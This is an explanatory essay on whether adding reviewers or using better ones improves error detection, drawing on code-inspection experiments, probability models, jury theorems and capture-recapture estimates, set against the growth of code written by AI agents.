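# Does widening the pool of reviewers improve detection of AI errors?

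## What is being compared when we ask for more reviewers or better ones?

In a review, someone who did not produce a piece of finished work checks it for errors. An organisation that wants its reviews to catch more errors can use more reviewers or better ones, but it can rarely afford both. Anyone who has people check what AI systems write now faces the same choice. Much of the evidence on it comes from software, where teams record who read what and what they objected to, and where someone can usually demonstrate that a faulty program is wrong.

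### Code review and inspection

In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a program, usually as a *pull request*, which contains a set of edits, a short description, and a request to merge the edits into the shared code. One or more colleagues read the edits when they have time and comment on particular lines. They then approve the change or send it back for the author to revise and resubmit. Automated tests usually run too, but they check only what someone thought to test.

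Formal inspection, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, is older and more elaborate. Several reviewers first read the same document separately. They then meet to go through it together while one of them logs the defects, and the author fixes the logged defects afterwards.

The difference matters when someone applies a result from one setting to the other. In an inspection, everyone sets time aside and reads the same pages. A reviewer of a pull request may skim it between meetings, and can often see a colleague's comments before forming a view, so two reviewers do not always provide two separate readings.

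### Defects, yield and false alarms

Suppose a function moves money between two bank accounts. Under the bank's rules, transfers up to and including 500 are free, larger ones cost 1, and customers may empty their accounts.

```python
def transfer(sender, receiver, amount):
    fee = 1 if amount >= 500 else 0
    if amount + fee <= sender.balance:
        sender.balance -= amount + fee
        receiver.balance += amount
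```

The `fee` line charges for a transfer of exactly 500, which should be free. This is a **defect**, an error that makes the work wrong or unsafe. A reviewer's preference for storing the 500 under a name instead of typing it into the line is a matter of style and does not count as a defect.

The function also never checks that the amount is positive. If a customer "sends" −100, the balance test passes, the subtraction adds 100 to that customer's account, and the last line takes 100 from the other person's. This defect is a **vulnerability** because an attacker can exploit it. Suppose nothing else in the function is wrong.

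If twenty programmers from one company each read it alone, fourteen might report the fee and five the missing check. The **detection probability** is the chance that a reviewer drawn at random from a given group finds a given defect. In this example, it is about 0.7 for the fee and 0.25 for the missing check. It depends on both the defect and the group. Twenty people who build payment systems might do far better on the missing check and no better on the fee, so an average score for reviewers can hide large differences between defects.

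**Yield** is the share of the defects present that a review finds. A reviewer who reports only the fee and one who reports only the negative amount both have a yield of one half, although any bank would much prefer the second report. Yield is also hard to measure in ordinary work, because nobody knows how many defects were there. Experimenters therefore plant defects or use material whose defects they already know.

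Finally, somebody will object that `<=` should be `<`, so that an account can never reach zero, although the bank allows zero. This is a **false alarm**, a report of a defect where there is none. It takes up the author's time even if the author recognizes the mistake, and if the author doesn't, the unnecessary change introduces a new defect. A reviewer who complained about every line would have a perfect yield but be useless, so a fair comparison has to count false alarms too.

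### What "more" and "better" can mean

An organisation can widen its pool of reviewers by assigning more people to each item, such as three programmers to the transfer function instead of one. Each reviewer's skill stays the same, but the organisation hopes that one will see what the others missed.

Widening the pool can also mean keeping the number of reviewers fixed and mixing their backgrounds. If nobody in a team has thought about negative amounts, a fourth reviewer from that team will probably find the fee error again. Someone from the fraud department may find the negative amount at once but miss the fee error. That person might be worth adding even if they are the weakest reviewer when judged alone.

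An organization can also open the work to anyone, as open-source projects do when they publish their code. The pool of potential reviewers is then enormous, but a project usually doesn't know how many outsiders have actually read a given file, let alone read it carefully.

To get better reviewing, an organisation can choose experts, which requires it to know who they are and secure their time. It can also train and guide the reviewers it has, for instance with a checklist that includes "what happens if the amount is negative?". Both approaches aim to raise the probability that each reading detects an error, whereas a larger headcount adds more readings.

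A fair comparison between more reviewers and better ones holds fixed the *effort budget*, the total reviewer time available. Four reviewers with an hour each use four hours. If they beat a single reviewer who had one hour, the extra time may explain the whole result. They should be compared with one reviewer who has four hours, or with one expert whose time costs as much as all of theirs. The calculation changes when the extra reviewers are unpaid volunteers, because the organisation pays only for sorting through what they send in.

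### Linus's law and Glass's objection

The best-known argument for more reviewers came from open source. Eric Raymond, a programmer and essayist, studied how Linus Torvalds ran the development of the Linux operating system and described the lesson in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999). In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named this Linus's law. University course notes on the book also quote a longer version, which says that with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

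That sentence claims both that somebody in a large crowd will find the defect and that somebody will know how to repair it. Raymond's first formulation did not separate the two claims. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part. Raymond accepted the correction but held that both steps tend to go fast with a large crowd.

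The claim about finding errors is the relevant one for deciding how to staff a review. A bank customer who notices that a balance rose after an odd transfer has found an error without reading any code, and a programmer who has never used the bank can then work out the cause. Raymond's crowd likewise included beta-testers, who run a program and see it misbehave. Code review is quite different, because the reviewer has to spot the error by reading the code, before anything has gone wrong.

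Robert Glass, a software engineer, listed the law among the fallacies in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), partly because nobody had produced evidence for it. He also cited research on reviews which found that the useful number of reviewers was between two and four, and that each reviewer beyond that uncovered new defects at a much lower rate. Adam Petersen, who reviewed the book, noted that Glass was not ranking open source above or below commercial software.

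Raymond and Glass could both be right, since a big enough crowd could eventually find every defect even with diminishing returns. But Linus's law doesn't say how many reviewers are enough, so any defect that survives for years can be put down to having too few, and no observation could count against the law. Researchers have since tested versions of it on real projects, but as a staffing rule it doesn't tell a manager what the next reviewer would add. Glass at least offered a figure, though it came from organised reviews and not from crowds of volunteers.

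### Why the question presses now

For a long time, few teams had to think hard about this. Reviews kept up with new code because of what *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) calls "a happy accident of relative speed", in which experienced engineers read code faster than their juniors wrote it. AI coding agents, which carry out programming tasks largely on their own, ended that balance. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the amount of code in each change landed by a human rose by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If the two figures describe the same changes, there is roughly three times as much code per developer to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

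The broadest measurements come from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They obtained records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover code changes, tickets in the task tracker Jira, calendar entries and the use of AI tools. Firms adopted the tools at different dates, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms than at others. The economists could therefore compare changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet done so, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tools. A firm that bought agents because a big project was about to start would violate that assumption.

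Their August 2026 version, with 718 firms and data to March, put the effect of agents at 23% more pull requests and 30% more lines of code, with no statistically significant rise in finished work. The November revision extends the data to August and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Its estimates are larger, as reported by Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*:

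| Measure | Change after a firm adopts AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Jira issues resolved (finished work) | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time spent in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Firms did move people towards review, but the queue still grew. Bug reports per developer showed no significant change. Woodruff interprets this as review still working under a heavy load, with reviewers catching the extra errors and sending them back. That is plausible and consistent with the additional comments. But bugs are reported only if somebody notices them and files a report, and Woodruff concedes that the paper has no data on outages and that firms which pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined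 than most. These figures also don't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, so they can't show whether reviewers who take longer and comment more are catching a larger share.

The revision also reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff concludes that a firm cannot clear the queue by hiring, since newcomers lack that knowledge. The figure shows whom teams ask to review, but not how much a reviewer unfamiliar with the code would have missed. An organisation can learn that only by asking such people to review.

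Pressure to speed up review will come regardless. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review accelerates as fast as coding. The exact figures are too uncertain to plan around, but so large a gap gives managers a strong reason to shorten reviews, whether or not the shorter reviews catch as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two combine only in fixed proportions, so more AI code does little without more human work.

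A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, gives some idea of how well reviewers understand the AI-generated code they read. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe took part and 325 finished. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits from the headline result that 45% regard review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. While 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as code written by people. Another 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked whether the code ran and passed its tests. A reviewer in that last group would approve the transfer function unless one of the tests happened to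 send a negative amount or exactly 500.

Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production. The rest would have trouble telling whether an added reviewer had helped.

Nearly half (47%) said their organisations have AI agents review code that those same agents wrote. It is doubtful whether this relieves the human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at one large software company and interviewed 24, and found that those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The teams with the worst backlogs may have been the keenest to try it, which would hide a real benefit. The most useful things, according to developers there, were management that gave review proper time and resources, code authors who dealt with more of the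 problems before submitting, and a decision about which concerns deserved a human reviewer's attention.

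## How much should an extra reviewer add in theory?

A programmer from that company has a 70% chance of finding the fee error in the bank-transfer function, and so a 30% chance of missing it. If two programmers read the function separately, and one missing the error doesn't change the other's chance of missing it, the probability that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the pair has a 91% chance of finding it. Under the same assumption, a second reader raises the chance of finding the missing check on negative amounts from 25% to 44%.

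The same reasoning works for any number of reviewers. If each has detection probability p, all n of them miss the defect with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula describes a *nominal team*, whose members work separately and then pool their findings without meeting. It also assumes the *any-reviewer rule*, under which a defect counts as found if at least one reviewer reports it. The nth reviewer helps only if all the earlier reviewers missed the defect, and so adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the chance of finding it. The expected number of defects found in a whole piece of work is the sum of the formula's results for each defect, using that defect's own p.

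Curves of this shape occur in practice. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted one to 11 studies in which users or evaluators looked for faults in software interfaces, and it described the growing number of finds well. A curve fitted to results is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, but medical researchers' screening of abstracts for relevant studies provides something closer to a forecast. According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues found that single reviewers missed 13.4% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. The formula predicts 0.134² = 1.8% for pairs, which is within the trial's margin of error. But screening abstracts is a fairly easy task, in which one person already catches most of the relevant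 studies.

### Easy defects and hard ones

Suppose a document contains ten defects, five easy and five hard. A generalist finds each easy one with probability 0.6 and each hard one with probability 0.05. A specialist finds each easy one with probability 0.7 and each hard one with probability 0.4.

| Reviewers | Easy defects found (of 5) | Hard defects found (of 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generalist | 3.00 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
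| 2 generalists | 4.20 | 0.49 | 4.69 |
| 4 generalists | 4.87 | 0.93 | 5.80 |
| 10 generalists | 5.00 | 2.01 | 7.01 |
| 1 specialist | 3.50 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 1 specialist and 1 generalist | 4.40 | 2.15 | 6.55 |
| 2 specialists | 4.55 | 3.20 | 7.75 |

The second generalist finds 1.44 more defects, the third 0.71 and the fourth 0.41, which looks a lot like the drop-off Glass reported beyond two to four reviewers. Returns fall this fast because the easy defects run out. They fall much more slowly for a hard defect. The first generalist adds five percentage points to the chance of finding it, and the tenth still adds about three.

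Four generalists find more defects in total than one specialist, 5.80 to 5.50, but on average they find fewer than one of the five hard defects, while the specialist finds two. Ten generalists are needed to match the specialist's 0.4 chance of finding a given hard defect, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.401 and nine generalists reach only 0.370. If a specialist's time costs three times as much as a generalist's, the same money buys three generalists, who find 5.39 defects in total, nearly as many as the specialist. The specialist still finds far more of the hard ones, so the choice depends mostly on how much worse it is to miss a hard defect than an easy one.

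A group may be unable to find some defects. If an error violates a banking rule that no generalist has heard of, p is 0 and the formula gives 0 for any number of generalists. Linus's law holds only if, for every defect, someone in the crowd has a real chance of seeing it, and even then the crowd may have to be very large. If p is 0.001, it takes 693 readers to have an even chance of finding the defect.

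### Why individual scores mislead

An organisation cannot test reviewers one at a time and predict from their average scores how a team of them would do. Mika Mäntylä, Kai Petersen and Dietmar Pfahl illustrate this with a hypothetical example of four defects and two review methods. Reviewers who use the first method find the defects with probabilities 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, while those who use the second have a 0.5 chance of finding each defect, so the average is 0.5 for both methods.

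A lone reviewer finds two defects on average with either method. Two reviewers who share the even method find 3, but two who share the uneven method find only 2.19, because the second mostly finds the same two defects again. If one reviewer has the uneven pattern and the other has its mirror image (0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95), they find 3.81 together, though each still averages two alone.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule. Let m be the chance that a reviewer of a given kind misses a particular defect, so that m is large for hard defects and small for easy ones. Two reviewers of that kind both miss a defect picked at random with probability

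average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

Squaring the average miss rate overestimates how many defects two reviewers will find unless every defect is equally hard to find, because the variance in miss rates across defects is never negative. The generalists in the table miss 67.5% of defects on average. Using only that average, we would expect two of them to find 5.44 defects and ten to find 9.80, but the correct figures are 4.69 and 7.01.

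When the two reviewers are of different kinds, A and B, the variance gives way to a covariance:

average of (m_A × m_B) = (average of m_A) × (average of m_B) + covariance of m_A and m_B

The covariance is negative when defects that are hard for one kind of reviewer tend to be easy for the other, as with the mirror-image pair. Such a pair misses fewer defects than one would expect from the two average miss rates.

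### Correlated misses

Reviewers often overlook the same defects. These *correlated misses* reduce what each added reviewer contributes, and they can arise even if reviewers don't influence each other. When one generalist misses a defect, it is probably a hard one, so the next generalist will probably miss it too. The table already includes this effect because it uses a separate probability for each kind of defect.

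Anything that affects several reviewers at once can also lead them to miss the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot does not make votes statistically independent, because the voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot, noisy room. Code reviewers may all read the same wrong comment above a function or have trained in the same place, and they lack even a secret ballot if they can see that a colleague has approved the change.

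Extra reviewers add less when they tend to miss the same defects. Suppose each reviewer finds a certain kind of defect 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, five reviewers find it 83% of the time and ten find it 97% of the time. Now suppose that a misleading comment makes every reviewer miss the defect in one case out of five, and that in the other four each reviewer independently has a 37.5% chance of finding it. Each reviewer still finds it 30% of the time on average, but five reviewers now find it only 72% of the time and ten only 79%, and no number of reviewers can exceed 80%. Because the individual rate is the same in both scenarios, it can't be used to tell them apart.

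Correlation between reviewers' errors also makes their agreement less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least two advisers would take each side on about 95% of the items. With a correlation of 0.5 between the random variables that determine whether each adviser is right, this happened on only 63%, and the whole panel was more likely to be wrong together. Approval of a change by all five of its reviewers may therefore be little stronger evidence than approval by one.

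The obvious remedy is to add a reviewer who works differently, and an experiment on railway signalling software gives some idea of how much that can help. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half of them to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. Each student then examined two simulated programs, each seeded with eight faults of a kind that real contractors had made. Littlewood and colleagues later took the miss rate for each fault and calculated what pairs would leave behind:

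| Who examines the program | Share of faults left |
|---|---|
| 1 checker | 42.6% |
| 1 tester | 48.3% |
| 2 checkers | 24.4% |
| 2 testers | 30.6% |
| 1 checker and 1 tester | 18.9% |

Working alone, testers did worse than checkers, but a checker gained more from being paired with a tester than with a second checker. The mixed pair missed fewer faults than the 20.6% that the two average miss rates would predict, because the two groups tended to miss different faults. About 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault in the second program, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another.

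The figures for pairs are calculated from people who worked alone, and the experimenters excluded 25 of the 88 students. The advantage of pairing a tester with a checker also depends on how common each kind of fault is. Testers missed 29% of faults involving the labels for train routes, while checkers missed 70%. These faults made up a quarter of the total. Littlewood and colleagues estimate that if they had made up half, two testers would have missed 19.2% of all faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. The researchers can prove only that a mixed pair does better when two checkers would do as well as two testers.

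### How many reviewers have to agree

The any-reviewer rule accepts false alarms as readily as real defects. Suppose five reviewers each have, independently, a 0.3 chance of finding a given defect and a 0.1 chance of raising a false alarm about a given correct passage. An organisation could act on any report, require a second one, or apply the *majority rule*, which counts a defect as found only if more than half of the reviewers report it.

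| Rule | Defect found | False alarm on a correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reviewer alone | 30% | 10% |
| Any of 5 (any-reviewer rule) | 83% | 41% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 47% | 8% |
| At least 3 of 5 (majority rule) | 16% | 0.9% |

Under the majority rule, five reviewers find about half as many defects as one would. The any-reviewer rule nearly triples the number of defects found but quadruples the false alarms. In a document with ten such defects and fifty correct passages, it would produce about eight genuine findings and twenty false ones, which somebody would have to sort. Requiring two reports finds more defects than a lone reviewer and raises fewer false alarms, but takes five times as much reading time.

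If sorting is easy, the any-reviewer rule is the best of these. It often is in software, where a reviewer who suspects the transfer function can send −100 and watch the balance go up. That result confirms the error even if four colleagues noticed nothing. Sorting is harder when nobody can run a decisive test, for instance when reviewers disagree about whether a design will hold up under heavy use. In practice, false alarms also tend to overlap because several people misread the same thing in the same way, which would bring the 41% down somewhat.

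Hiring a specialist to find defects that other reviewers miss is mostly a waste if a defect counts only when reviewers agree on it. In a group of one specialist from the earlier example and four generalists, someone finds a given hard defect 51% of the time. A majority finds it 0.6% of the time, because at least two generalists have to notice it too.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

A theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 nevertheless supports majority voting. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time,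 a group of five decides correctly 68% of the time and a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

When a defect is present, the five reviewers in the last table fail the theorem's condition on competence, because each misses the defect 70% of the time. Adding reviewers therefore makes a majority vote less likely to find it. One reviewer finds the defect 30% of the time, a majority of three 22% and a majority of five 16%, and the rate keeps falling towards zero as the group grows.

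Reviewers who miss most defects can still look competent on average. Suppose one passage in twenty contains a defect, and each reviewer gives the right verdict on 87% of passages, mostly by approving the sound ones. A majority vote of five reviewers is right on 95%, but so is a panel that approves everything unread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general competence from competence under each possible state of the facts, which requires a judge to be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Reviewers of mostly correct code can easily have the first kind of competence and lack the second.

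A deeper problem is that the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence are hard to satisfy together. Voters who share misleading evidence are not independent. A theorist can restore independence by holding that evidence fixed, but when the evidence misleads most people, the competence assumption fails. The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann have a version of the theorem that requires only a tendency towards competence, that is, circumstances help voters at least as often as they mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but their accuracy levels off below certainty because a group of any size will usually be wrong when the evidence misleads most of its members.

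Unequal skill also causes problems. If two reviewers who give the right verdict 60% of the time join one who manages 90%, majority voting brings the accuracy down to 79%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for AI systems that judge other models' output. The best judge alone did better than the panel's vote, and errors overlapped so heavily that the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Under the any-reviewer rule, by contrast, adding a weak reviewer who works separately can never lower the chance of finding a defect, though it does add false alarms and take up the reviewer's time.

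### Estimating what everyone missed

All these calculations assume known detection probabilities, which an organisation rarely has, but it can learn something from the overlap between reviewers' findings. Biologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

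Suppose one reviewer reports 12 defects, another reports 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If those 12 are a fair sample, the second reviewer found about half of all the defects there are, and since that reviewer found 10, there should be about 20 in total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about 4 remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same number from a table of who found what:

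| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | ? |

If the reviewers are independent, the second reviewer's ratio of finds to misses should be the same whether or not the first found the defect. The top row has 6 to 6, so the bottom row should have 4 to 4.

The method assumes that the work stays the same between the two readings, so the author can't fix defects after the first reviewer's comments. Someone also has to recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same defect, because each missed match shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate. False alarms left on the lists inflate it too. The reviewers must also work independently. The estimate comes out too low if the second reviewer has read the first one's comments, which increases the overlap, and too high if each reviewer specialises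 in a different type of defect, which reduces it. Inspectors in Adam Porter's experiments often found no defects in common, in which case the formula divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman avoids this by adding one to the overlap when estimating the missing cell. In the example, it gives 6 × 4 / 7 = 3.4 remaining defects instead of 4.

The assumption most likely to fail is that all defects are equally easy to find. In the earlier document with five easy and five hard defects, two generalists find 3.25 each on average, with 1.81 in common, and the uncorrected formula gives an estimate of 5.8 defects. They have found 4.69 between them, so they would conclude that about one remains, when more than five do. Their estimate is too low because they tend to find the same easy defects, which makes their search look more thorough than it was. Two specialists, who also have a reasonable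 chance of finding the hard defects, would estimate 9.3, close to the true total of ten.

Tests on real inspections also found that the estimates tended to be too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had separately read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. It combined their individual results to simulate every possible team of a given size, then compared six estimators. None was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors, and the best one for teams of three was 27% too low at the median. For larger teams, the estimators that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had the smallest typical errors.

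El-Emam and Laitenberger are more hopeful about using the method with two inspectors, because a manager doesn't need the exact number of defects, only a decision on whether to have the document inspected again. Suppose the manager wants an inspection to find at least 57% of the defects, and the inspectors have found 20 out of 30. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, so the inspection appears to have found 83% of the defects instead of 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the manager is still right to let the document pass. In simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects, across 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector skill, Chapman's version of the method led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

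That is a lenient standard, and underestimating the number of defects is the dangerous error because it makes the review look more complete than it was. If the inspectors had found only 14 of the 30 defects, the same 20% error would have made their 47% look like 58%, and the document would have passed when it shouldn't have. Defects that neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate, because they never appear on either list.

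## What happened when experiments varied the number of reviewers?

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) compared teams of two and four reviewers on a live commercial project at the telecommunications company Lucent. Four reviewers did no better than two, though they should find noticeably more defects if reviewers miss them independently. The question mattered to Lucent because a typical release of the software for one of its telephone switches needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or even more participants.

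### The Lucent experiment

The team was building a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, for the switch's developers. Over 18 months it held 88 inspections of new code, in pieces averaging about 300 lines. For each piece, Harvey Siy, a doctoral student who had joined the project to run the experiment, randomly chose the number of reviewers per session (one, two or four) and the number of sessions (one or two). When there were two sessions, he also randomly chose whether the author had to repair the defects found in the first before the second began. The second session always had different reviewers.

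Siy drew most of the reviewers from a pool of 11 programmers. All had at least five years at the company, though few had much experience with C++, the language of the project. Each reviewer read the code alone, without a checklist, and then the reviewers met its author to agree on a list of defects.

| Reviewers per session | One session | Two sessions, repairs in between | Two sessions, no repairs in between | Inspections |
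|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| 2 | 26 | 4 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 13 | not tried | not tried | 13 |

In single sessions, two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, but four found no more than two. Two sessions with two reviewers each did no better than one session with four. Effort rose significantly each time the total number of reviewers doubled, regardless of the number of sessions. Porter and colleagues concluded that going from four reviewers to two might save a lot of effort without reducing the number of defects found.

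The overall analysis showed no significant effect of any of these arrangements on the number of defects found. The poor result for lone reviewers comes from a narrower comparison that rests on only seven inspections, because the project stopped using lone reviewers in early 1995, when they seemed to be finding too few defects. The result is still fairly credible. Lone reviewers worked only in the earlier part of the project, which should have favored them, since inspections found a median of 18 defects per thousand lines in the first three months and only 10 after that.

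That drop also shows how rough the measurements were. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers could not calculate yield. They tried capture-recapture but gave it up because its statistical assumptions did not fit their data and reviewers often found no defects in common. Instead they compared defects found per thousand lines, which is fair only if all the code starts with about the same density of defects. They admitted that this was inaccurate.

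The counts were also small. Only 18% of the issues recorded in the meetings were true defects, while 22% were false alarms and 60% concerned readability or coding style. At the overall median of 12 true defects per thousand lines, a 300-line piece of code yields three or four, so one unusually clean or sloppy piece can easily hide the contribution of an extra reviewer.

### Where the extra findings went

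Porter and colleagues looked for the step at which the larger teams lost their advantage. Before the meeting, each member of a team of four found about as many defects as each member of a pair. Reviewers on the same team rarely found the same defects, and the median overlap was zero for both team sizes. During the meetings, teams of four found about as many new defects as pairs did.

These results are hard to reconcile with the main one. Across all inspections, about 30% of defects first came up in the meeting. Suppose a pair finds ten defects, three of them in the meeting, so that each reviewer found 3.5 beforehand. Four reviewers would then find 14 beforehand and three more in the meeting, for a total of 17, so the larger teams should have found about 70% more than the pairs.

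The researchers suspected that real defects were being lost in the meetings, because teams of four threw out a larger share of the issues that individuals had brought. Halling and Biffl (2002), in *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, provide direct evidence that this happens. They compared the defects that members of 31 teams had found in a requirements document before their meetings with the defects each team reported afterwards. The teams reported significantly fewer defects than their members had found between them, at every level of severity, because the meetings lost more defects than they added.

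Meetings were less likely to drop a defect if several reviewers had found it beforehand. At Lucent, almost every defect brought to the meeting had been found by only one reviewer. A meeting that tends to drop such defects works a little like the majority rule, and hard defects are the most affected.

But meetings can't be the whole explanation. If large meetings lose defects, two pairs that meet separately should do better than a group of four. At Lucent, they did no better than a group of four or even a single pair, although the two pairs found almost entirely different defects. Chance variation in the code probably explains much of this. A later reanalysis linked far more of the variation to the code and the individual reviewers than to how the inspections were organised.

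An experiment can easily miss a real difference between team sizes. In *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000) simulated comparisons between teams of two and teams of four in which the larger teams really were better. The statistical test detected the difference 58% of the time with five teams of each size and 96% of the time with ten. Lucent had more inspections than that, with 26 single-session inspections by pairs and 13 by fours, but these may still have been too few. Each Lucent team read different code with an unknown number of defects, while every team in the simulation read the same document with 19 defects.

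The Lucent result is therefore weak evidence that the third and fourth reviewers found nothing new, but better evidence that a manager who doubles an inspection team can't count on seeing the benefit.

These findings don't mean that teams should stop meeting, because someone would still have to sort true defects from the other issues reviewers report. Lucent's meetings did some of this sorting as well as finding new defects: true defects made up 13% of the issues in individual reports and 18% of those recorded at meetings. Boodoo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Philip Johnson and Danu Tjahjono in which undergraduates who met as a group raised fewer false alarms than nominal groups did. The meetings took more effort, though, and the researchers could not show that meeting helped the groups find more defects.

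### How much a second person adds

An extra reviewer can never shorten a nominal team's pooled list, so studies of such teams are mainly useful for showing how fast the list grows. In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) compiled 13 data sets in which at least ten people had looked for defects separately. A second person increased the number of defects found by 51.5% on average, with a range of 25% to 78%.

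If all defects were equally hard to find and people missed them independently, a second person would find the same share of the remaining defects as the first found of the total. If that share is p, the gain over one person alone is 1 − p. The last column below gives this predicted gain for six of the data sets.

| Task | Found by one person | Found by two | Gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
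| Reading requirements for 2 hours | 9% | 16% | 78% | 91% |
| Reading requirements for 6 hours | 21% | 34.5% | 64% | 79% |
| Testing a text editor for 2 hours | 14% | 22% | 59% | 86% |
| Testing a text editor with no time limit | 21% | 31% | 50% | 79% |
| Inspecting the usability of software | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 75% |
| Writing automated tests for small programs | 55% | 72% | 31% | 45% |

A second reviewer helps most where the first finds the least, as the theory suggests. But the gain is always smaller than predicted, as one would expect if both reviewers tend to find the same easy defects.

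The average of 51.5% is only a rough guide. The 13 data sets come from five studies, and most concern people who ran a program or judged how easy it was to use. Only three involve reading a software document for defects, and those three cover the same 180 readers after two, four and six hours. Adding a second person also doubles the time spent.

The 180 readers come from an experiment by Biffl and Halling (2003), in *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams*. New defects kept appearing even after 20 readers, but the average cost of the defects that the last reader added rose faster than the effort invested. Beyond a certain team size, mixing reading methods mattered more than adding another person. *Influence of team size and defect detection technique on inspection effectiveness* (Biffl and Gutjahr, 2001) describes an earlier model in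 which the benefit of another inspector who uses the same method also shrinks quickly, until it no longer covers the cost.

Pooling can also combine the results of whole teams. Boodoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 graduate students formed nine teams of three, and each team held its own meeting. The average team found 35% of the defects, and all nine together found 78%. This was a large improvement for nine times the work, but the nine teams would have found 98% if they had been independent and the defects equally hard to find.

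### Splitting a fixed amount of time

An organisation with a fixed number of reviewing hours has to choose between a few long readings and many short ones. In Biffl and Halling's data, the choice seems to make little difference. One person who read for four hours found 18% of the defects, and two who read for two hours each together found 16%. With six hours in total, one reader found 21% and three readers found 22.5%.

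The two-hour figures count what those people had found by then, but they were free to continue. Mäntylä and Itkonen suspected that real time pressure would change the result, and tested this with 130 students on a software testing course in Helsinki. The students had to find defects in a text editor by using it rather than reading its code. The researchers had planted 24 defects in the relevant features, which also contained some genuine ones.

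In the first year, 79 students had two hours each in a supervised classroom. In the second year, 51 students tested the same features in their own time and reported spending an average of just under ten hours. The researchers then randomly combined the students' individual results into nominal teams.

| Testers | Total time | Defects found, on average | Share of findings that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
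| 1 without a time limit | 9.9 hours | 11.3 | 73% |
| 1 with two hours | 2 hours | 7.6 | 82% |
| 2 with two hours each | 4 hours | 12.1 | 78% |
| 5 with two hours each | 10 hours | 19.3 | 69% |

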